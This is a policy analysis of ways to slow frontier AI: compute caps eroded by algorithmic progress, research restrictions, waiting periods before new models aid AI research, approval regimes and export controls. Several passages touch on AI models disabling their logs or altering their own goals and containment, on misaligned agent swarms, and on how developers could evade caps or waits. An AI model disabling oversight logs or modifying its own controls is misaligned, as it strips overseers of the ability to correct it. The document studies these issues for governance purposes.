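A fixed cap permits more capable models every year because of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log *F* / log *r* years to fall by a factor of *F*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60.

The low figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The high one comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each level of a capability index, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least compute yet, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The weighted average was 60-fold a year and the median 16-fold. He expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80%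 chance of a figure between 2 and 200. A commenter on the forum version of the post thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score was believable, but that it overstated progress in the algorithms themselves.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote it, calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day.

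| Yearly reduction in required compute | Years to a hundredfold reduction | Years to a ten-thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20-fold (Scher's expectation) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold (Scher's weighted average) | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The draft treaty monitors training runs between 10^22 FLOP and its cap of 10^24, a hundredfold range. If dangerous capabilities take 10^26 FLOP today, a hundredfold reduction in the compute they need, through better algorithms, would bring them within the cap. A second would bring them down to 10^22 FLOP, which anyone may use without permission. A government that adopted the cap and did nothing about algorithms might have two years before dangerous capabilities could be trained within it, and it would be unwise to count on four.

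The cap might slow algorithmic progress too. In experiments Ho reports, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the best methods help mainly in large runs, researchers who can't do large runs will gain less from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

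However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Both findings could be right, because testing an idea properly may take much more compute than inventing it. Developers could also keep using existing large models as teachers. In an early example that Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the compute. So a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

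### Many small sites and longer thinking

Training methods that tolerate slow links, like those described earlier, create another way around a cap. Barnett cites a group that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2026. Suppose a group hid 16 H100s at each of 100 sites, for about $50 million in all. On the draft treaty's assumptions, the network would reach 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days, or in about a month at a quarter of the assumed efficiency. The treaty would make such a network illegal, but enforcers would still have to find it.

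Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that a large model doesn't fit, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training. But lowering the permitted size would subject more people to inspection, and a competent group might disguise its traffic.

A developer can also make a trained model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. A cap on training compute doesn't count this inference, though Aguirre's speed limit would restrict it to some extent. Barnett thinks dangerous gains from longer inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That doesn't apply to what a model can do on modest hardware. The parameters of the top open-weights models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored,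 16 H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is just enough to run one of these models.

### Is compute the right thing to limit?

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Both proxies are imprecise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but Epoch AI reports that it does much better on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. A compute rule treats the two models alike. Aguirre also thinks an expert virology system might deserve strict controls even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own, and such a system could be quite small. Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute doesn't track every risk.

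The MIRI authors say they would rather limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and testing the finished model is too late for a rule meant to prevent that model from being built. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. These are good reasons to base a cap on compute, but they are weaker for a law that only regulates release, since by then officials can test the model itself.

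A cap based on compute needs frequent revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to decide when to revise it. For example, if a new model needed only a tenth of the compute to match an earlier one, regulators might cut the cap to a tenth of its previous level. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The European Commission can already adjust its threshold without a new law, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise theirs.

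But each time regulators lower the cap, it restricts more people. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year and regulators lower the cap to match, a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 10^22 after two years and 10^20 after four. One H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s reaches 10^20 in about three days. By then the rule would apply to university students and small firms, and no inspectorate could enforce it.

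### Why restrict research as well?

To avoid that outcome, the MIRI researchers would restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. They argue that this is necessary even on the lowest estimate of progress, a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a developer could do the work of 16 chips with about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A method quite different from today's neural networks might need so little compute that a cap would be irrelevant.

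The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that could escape monitoring, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

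That boundary would be hard to draw. A chemist who finds a faster way to train a network on molecules may well have found a faster way to train a chatbot, and may not know it. The office would have to rule on many such cases, and its staff would need to understand frontier AI better than most of the people they were regulating.

Scher lists 28 ways to support or check compliance. At known AI companies, software could read all the code and flag new training methods, and auditors could work on site full-time, as US inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Finding secret projects would depend more on whistleblowers, spies and interviews with researchers. Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on a monitored cluster and look for unfamiliar methods. If a secret team invented a method using a few hidden chips and then tried to use it on a large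 declared cluster, inspectors could see it. The review would miss a team with its own hidden data centre, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier, which is a manageable number to watch. He guesses that making such research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold reduction in required compute that now takes two years would take at least 20. This calculation is very rough and assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it themselves, they would be easy to copy, and a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts.

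### What would the limits cost science?

Researchers close to the restricted areas would lose a good deal of freedom. Scher's list includes software that records what they do on their work computers, phone-free offices, official review before they publish, and lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Computer scientists in the restricted areas would also have to stop sharing code as they write it, as they often do now.

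The MIRI authors' own list is difficult to reconcile with their hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Advances in making AI chips often help to make phone processors too, and scientists who model the climate or simulate proteins increasingly use AI chips. A ban on better AI chips would hold these fields back even though the treaty permits their research. There is a precedent in cryptography, which the United States controlled as a munition until 1996. In many products, private companies had to do without the strong encryption that online banking now depends on.

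Scher warns that governments could misuse the same powers for surveillance and political repression, or apply them clumsily and stop legitimate work. Even a government with no interest in safety would value permission to read every file at an AI company. Scher prefers automated checks that pass only suspicious cases to a person. These would be less intrusive, but researchers would have to trust whoever configured the software.

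### Which losses could governments undo?

Barnett asks which developments would take away a government's ability to restrain AI later, and classifies them by how reversible they are.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and gains from longer inference; the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of models that can run and spread on their own |
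| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a wider spread of AI power among states |
| Reversible | Owners defeating the monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Most of the losses that can be reversed are political. A government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them after a serious accident, but nobody can withdraw a training method once it is known. Barnett also counts trained models among the irreversible losses, because no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted one. Training leaves many copies and saved versions on different machines, and a rival government would have no reason to believe that all of them had been deleted. Inspectors would then have to watch every cluster that could run the model, and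 running it takes only a few chips, while training it might have taken 10,000 or more.

Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early. They would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, and require companies to report their models' capabilities. These measures mostly supply information, and companies could keep training while governments put them in place.

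This is a strong argument for cheap preparations. It is a much weaker argument for the cap itself, because someone could say in any year that the point of no return might be near, however much would be lost by stopping. The table also records Barnett's judgement, not a measurement. He works at MIRI, as do the people who wrote the draft treaty and made the 60-fold estimate, and the institute has long favoured a halt. But a fixed cap would not hold for long even on Epoch AI's lower figure, which still implies a hundredfold erosion in two years.

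The draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models without checks on what they were used for, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption already looks out of date. Less than a year later, Anthropic announced that Claude was making most of the contributions to the company's code. Barnett says governments must monitor inference on any model that can substantially help build a dangerous successor. A company that already had such a model could obey a training cap and still use the model to find methods that made the cap obsolete.

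## Would waiting periods or government approval slow AI that builds AI?

Compute caps leave companies free to use their existing models for AI research. Waiting periods and approval rules can restrict that use directly.

### What a wait does to the loop

Researchers at a frontier company use their newest model to write training code, suggest experiments and sort data. If it speeds up their work, they finish the next model sooner. That model is better at the same work, so the one after it may arrive sooner still. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which AI does 1% of the work of building a new AI, then 5%, then 50%. If AI did half the work in almost no time, a six-month project would take three months. If it did 90%, the project would take about 18 days.

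Real research speeds up less than this, because experiments still need chips and time to run. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, even though Claude was writing most of the company's code. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of that speedup to AI doing AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

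Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days, using its newest model throughout. If all frontier work stopped during a waiting period after each new model, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 240 days and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 270. In three years, the company would produce about 4.5 generations with the 60-day wait or four with the 90-day wait, instead of six.

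The waiting periods under discussion would delay only the new model, so researchers could keep working with the old one. The time they lose depends on how much slower they work without the new model. At 60% of full speed, they would do 36 days' work in a 60-day waiting period and lose 24 days.

| Wait | Delay if all work stops | Delay if work continues at 60% speed | Delay if work continues at 90% speed |
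|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | About 6 days | About 1 day |
| 60 days | 60 days | 24 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 36 days | 9 days |

METR's figures suggest that 60% is a low estimate for now. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the gain, losing all of that help would reduce the pace to 1.2 times the old one, or 60% of the doubled pace. Losing only the newest model should slow progress less, because the previous one also helps. So a 90-day wait today would probably add less than 36 days to a six-month generation.

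The wait would delay AI research more if new models sped up that research more. If a new model made researchers five times as fast as the old one did, withholding it for 90 days would delay their work by 72 days. A 90-day wait would also limit how often improvements can feed back into research to about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait, however capable the models become. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

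### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build the next generation had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer, and he had seen from the Hugging Face breach what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. He asked companies to let external evaluators work within them, democracies to help their companies agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he wanted limited antitrust exemptions so that rivals could cooperate on safety.

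The essay of 30 November turns this into an outline for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, summarises its five rules in some detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a model's release, internal use or training.
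- Evaluators from the government or licensed private organisations would work inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Work on safety, security and alignment would probably be exempt.
- The agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that lacked them even if the model posed no imminent danger.

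Risk assessments and evaluators supply information, while the waiting period slows companies down. The testing and safeguard rules also slow them down whenever a model fails. Suppose the agency required any model able to run a week-long research project alone to have a monitor that catches 99% of attempts to disable its logs. A company whose monitor caught 90% would have to stop and improve it. The length of the delay would depend on the company's own safety work, so the company would have a good reason to do that work early. It would also have a reason to build a monitor that does well only on the agency's test.

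Amodei prefers this to a compute cap, and suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, could do the job. CAISI would need to grow, and the Institute for Progress proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that there were not yet metrics for recursive self-improvement or a supply of certified assessors.

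### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

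The six weeks would probably slow development far more than the 14 days, because they postpone a training run outright. But researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model may be better when it arrives, which would make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This mainly affects customers. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and similar work, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Moving that many skilled people should slow capability research somewhat, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

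A commenter quoted by Hot Air accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint. But Freedom Bunker notes that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. This is some evidence against the accusation, because it shows that the explanation wasn't invented for the essay, but it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

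### Evaluators inside the companies

A waiting period is hard to enforce from outside. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts it with the SALT treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count. An evaluator working on site could ask which model the research team is using and check the logs.

Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied to the September version that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with large fines. Without that enforcement, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator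 who works beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

Under the November outline, a law would require the evaluators and the government would employ or license them, which addresses the first point but not the second. One remedy comes from banking, where the main regulator of US national banks pays its examiners out of fees it charges the banks. A similar levy could fund decent salaries without letting any company set its own evaluator's pay.

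Giving evaluators enough access is also difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised access, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A statute could let evaluators see everything and restrict only what they publish.

### A ban instead of a wait

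Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said in September that Amodei's plan "doesn't go nearly far enough", and two weeks later announced a Human Control Over AI Act. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would outlaw AI that recursively improves itself, and any model that alters its own basic goals or the controls used to contain it and shut it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models and receive reports from auditors inside every lab. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties.

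Casar would deal with self-improvement through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which covers any system able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

| | Amodei's outline | Khanna's act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage, December 2026 | Essay | Announced in September | In committee |
| What it restricts | Using a new model to improve later ones | Models that improve themselves | Systems with the capacity to automate AI research |
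| Until when | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides | Safeguards exist and the agency approves | No end date |
| If officials do nothing | The model may join research after the wait | The ban continues | The ban continues |

If the agency were slow or understaffed, Amodei's waiting period would expire, but Khanna's ban would stay in place indefinitely. Supporters of a ban would call an indefinite ban the right default for a dangerous activity. Opponents would say it lets a hostile administration stop an industry by doing nothing.

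EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that in December Khanna also called for a verified global pause on self-improving AI, but conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon under Trump.

### When is an AI doing AI research?

Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters data or makes chips run more efficiently, which companies have relied on for years. At the other, a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor does the same. He thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do this. Current practice is somewhere in between. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list in which a critic says Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

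Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target of Khanna's bill as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". If the law used that definition, a company could avoid it by paying an engineer to approve changes that nobody reads. To prevent this, the law would have to require that people understand the changes, and an inspector would have to test whether they did.

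A rule could instead be based on what the model can do, as the Sanders–Casar bill is. That avoids arguments about supervision but would cover models that companies already sell.

A rule could instead depend on what the model is being used for, which is Amodei's approach. Read literally, his waiting period would bar a new model from fixing a bug in a data filter. That would cause little disruption, because the previous model could fix the bug. A broad definition can therefore work for a waiting period, but in a permanent ban it would outlaw the way these companies write software.

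Even so, a developer could get around a carelessly written waiting period. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release ten models, each 5% better than the last by some measure, and finish 63% ahead without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. A company could also use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ended, or train the old model on the new one's answers, so the rule would have to cover partly trained versions and their outputs. And if the new model went on sale during the wait, a rival lab could use it for research while its maker could not, unless the law covered every frontier developer.

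The simplest rule in practice might be to restrict access. For 60 or 90 days, the teams that improve models would not be able to use the new model from their accounts or computing clusters, and evaluators would check the logs. The exemption for safety work would need monitoring, because a better method for training honest models may also train more capable ones.

### Approval in practice: June 2026

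The United States has already had something like an approval system, though no statute created it. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

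On 10 June Amodei argued that the order should go further and require testing, including for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same day, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. On 12 June the government used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. House Democrat Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

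OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice. A company can refuse such a request, but refusing is risky when the government can withdraw a product by other means.

These episodes show that officials can act fast. The restrictions on Fable 5 came three days after Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June, far sooner than any formal administrative process would allow. But in both episodes officials restricted access to finished models, and neither episode is known to have delayed a training run.

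Officials could act quickly because they had wide discretion. Export law was not written for judging whether a chatbot is safe, so companies had no published safety standard to meet and could not predict who would be stopped next. Such discretion lets an official respond to an unforeseen danger, but it also lets them favour a friendly company. The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with written grounds and time limits.

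Outsiders also could not check how officials had used it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for hacking ability could help attackers. But the government could publish the dates of its requests, the general type of risk and the outcome without revealing the test.

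### Whose interests would the rules serve?

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race when the first essay appeared. A mandatory waiting period could slow rivals that might otherwise overtake it, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Hot Air carries a complaint that a bill Anthropic has circulated would apply at a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used for today's frontier models. However, Anthropic says it based the bill on the June framework, which also required more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026) and would therefore cover few small firms.

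The content of that bill is better evidence against the company. Under the October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* explains that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, and that no other agency could order a halt. About six weeks later, Amodei was asking for power to block models that posed no imminent danger. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. As an easy test, he suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

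Other critics think the plan is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days if all progress stopped during them, or by about 34 days if work continued at 60% speed. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that the company may lengthen it. That is true, but a wait this short would do more to test the procedure than to slow development.

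Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes the same complaint about the 60 to 90 days, arguing that the plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time may only give risky work official approval. Their objection counts against the testing and safeguard rules, which depend on such judgements, much more than against a waiting period, which applies to safe and dangerous models alike.

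From the other direction, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The secrecy of the June episodes makes that fear reasonable, and is a good argument for requiring officials to publish their reasons and for a right of appeal. Hot Air adds that the rules would bind only American labs. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down too, the earlier figures imply that a 90-day wait would shorten that lead by at most 72 days over two generations.

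Like a purpose limit, an approval rule that applies only at release doesn't restrict a company's internal research, which is why Amodei's outline also covers internal training and use. According to the critic's list that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's own record here is poor because the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 contains no binding rules on internal deployment. If Congress leaves internal use to company policy, a company whose model is blocked from sale can still use every copy of it to build its successor.

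## How much delay would these measures buy, and at what cost?

A waiting period may delay a developer by weeks, and a low compute cap may delay it by years. A simple model for comparing the two treats progress as the product of the hardware that developers train on and the efficiency of their algorithms.

Suppose training hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined gain of twelvefold a year. If a worrying capability needs a thousandfold gain over today's combined level, developers reach it in log 1,000 / log 12 years, or about 2.8. If a law freezes hardware at today's level, algorithms have to supply the whole gain, which takes log 1,000 / log 3 years, or about 6.3. The freeze therefore delays the capability by about 3.5 years.

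At the highest estimate of how fast a compute cap erodes, algorithms improve sixtyfold a year. Developers would then need about 1.3 years without a freeze and 1.7 years with one, so the delay shrinks to about five months.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other measures. It assumes that today's largest training runs use about 10^27 FLOP. As in the previous section's example, it also assumes that each generation takes 180 days and that work continues at 60% speed during a wait.

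| Measure | Delay if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Delay if they improve 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, chip register | None by themselves | None by themselves |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 90-day wait after each new model | 7 months | 3 months |
| Hardware growth cut from 4-fold to 2-fold a year | 1.1 years | 2 months |
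| Hardware frozen at today's level | 3.5 years | 5 months |
| Cap at 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 years | 1.6 years |
| Cap at 10^24 FLOP | 9.8 years | 2.1 years |

Purpose limits and network isolation would add little delay, since they mostly don't restrict training. The figures for the two caps are upper limits because they assume developers start from scratch, but developers could keep today's models and use them to train new ones. All the figures also assume full compliance. If algorithms improve quickly, a 90-day wait would add more than half as much delay as a complete hardware freeze, which would be far harder to enforce.

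### Which growth rates are right?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, slightly faster than assumed here. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so growth in training compute may slow without any law. If it slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a freeze would buy 2.9 years of delay instead of 3.5.

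*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly three- to fourfold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures how fast the price of running open models at a given benchmark score fell, after dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, a freeze would bring 11 years of delay. But the 1.6-fold figure leaves out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

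MIRI's sixtyfold estimate is for catching up with existing models. This should be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can copy published methods and train on the leading models' answers. The estimate is therefore probably too high for a goal that nobody has reached yet. It is more useful for estimating how soon a second or tenth developer could follow the first.

### If better algorithms need more chips

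The calculation so far assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of how much hardware researchers have. The evidence on compute caps makes that assumption doubtful.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. It assumes that new methods come from experiments and that experiments need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In an illustrative slowdown, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

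The delay in reaching the thousandfold goal depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress relies on hardware. Cutting hardware growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves its growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress doesn't rely on hardware, the cut delays developers by 1.1 years. If it does, all progress runs at half speed and the delay is 2.8 years. In that case, a complete freeze on hardware growth would slow progress almost to a stop.

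The forecast explicitly rules out recursive self-improvement through software alone, which worries many supporters of slowing AI. The effect also depends on what the law limits. A limit on the total number of AI chips would leave fewer for experiments, but a cap on the size of a single training run would free chips for experiments and might speed up algorithmic progress.

### How far have export controls set China back?

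The nearest thing to a real trial is the US effort to keep advanced chips from China, which became much stricter in October 2022. Estimates of the remaining gap disagree:

- CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- Stanford's AI Index had the top American model ahead by just 2.7% in March, according to MeriTalk (2026).
- DW (2026) reported in the summer that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months.

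Stanford's and CAISI's comparisons disagree partly because they measure different things. Stanford's uses scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers (Rogelberg, 2026), while CAISI's uses a suite of benchmarks. Two models can please users about equally and still differ on hard tasks. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

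None of these figures measures the delay that the controls caused, because that depends on what would have happened without them, as Miller points out in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Chinese companies also have less money than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. If lack of money would have put Chinese labs four months behind even without the controls, then the controls account for only four months of an eight-month gap.

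The Institute for Progress attributes all eight months to the controls. It estimates that they give the United States about ten times as much AI compute as China. The American advantage in chip production is 50- to 100-fold, but approved sales, smuggling and rented chips narrow the gap in compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also finds a strong effect on hardware. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

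Lawfare (2026) presents the opposite view, that three years of tightening controls opened no lasting gap and may have helped China catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis that similarly argues scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised costs and DeepSeek responded with models that needed less compute. But a gap can narrow under controls and still be wider than it would have been without them. Lawfare also notes that Chinese open-weights models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, though this is better evidence of their low price than of equal capability.

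As a rough check, the simple model puts a developer with a tenth of the hardware log 10 / log 12 years behind, or about 11 months. The measured gap is eight months, and distillation from American models probably explains part of the difference. The Institute for Progress cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. Having a tenth of the chips therefore seems to delay a follower by months rather than years. A worldwide freeze would probably have a greater effect, because the others would have no advancing leader to copy.

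### Short bans and late releases

In April 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people turned to tools to bypass the block. In a later study of a larger group, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. Neither study measures delay to frontier development, because OpenAI could keep training its models in the United States.

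The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic show how a narrow order can cut off people it doesn't cover. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the government required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

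Releasing a model late delays only the people who have no substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) develops this point for open-weights models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two graduates of Brown University published their own copy in August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

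### Who pays for the delay?

The most obvious drawback of delay is that people wait longer for any benefits of the next models. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the old and the sick lose most, because they may die before any cure arrives, while young and healthy people can accept more delay for the sake of caution.

A freeze could also hurt the wider economy by reducing investment. According to the Brookings comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. If a freeze led them to cancel a third of that, spending would fall by about $217 billion, or roughly 0.7% of US output. Some of the money would go to other uses, and many data centres would still be worth building to serve existing models, so the lasting loss would be smaller.

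Leading companies would gain market power. A newcomer could not overtake them by building a larger cluster, and they would keep their models, their customers and the data those customers supply. There is little evidence on how large this effect would be. Market concentration might also reduce the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a market above a critical size race towards AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it. Consolidation in such a market can sometimes improve welfare, though customers might pay higher prices.

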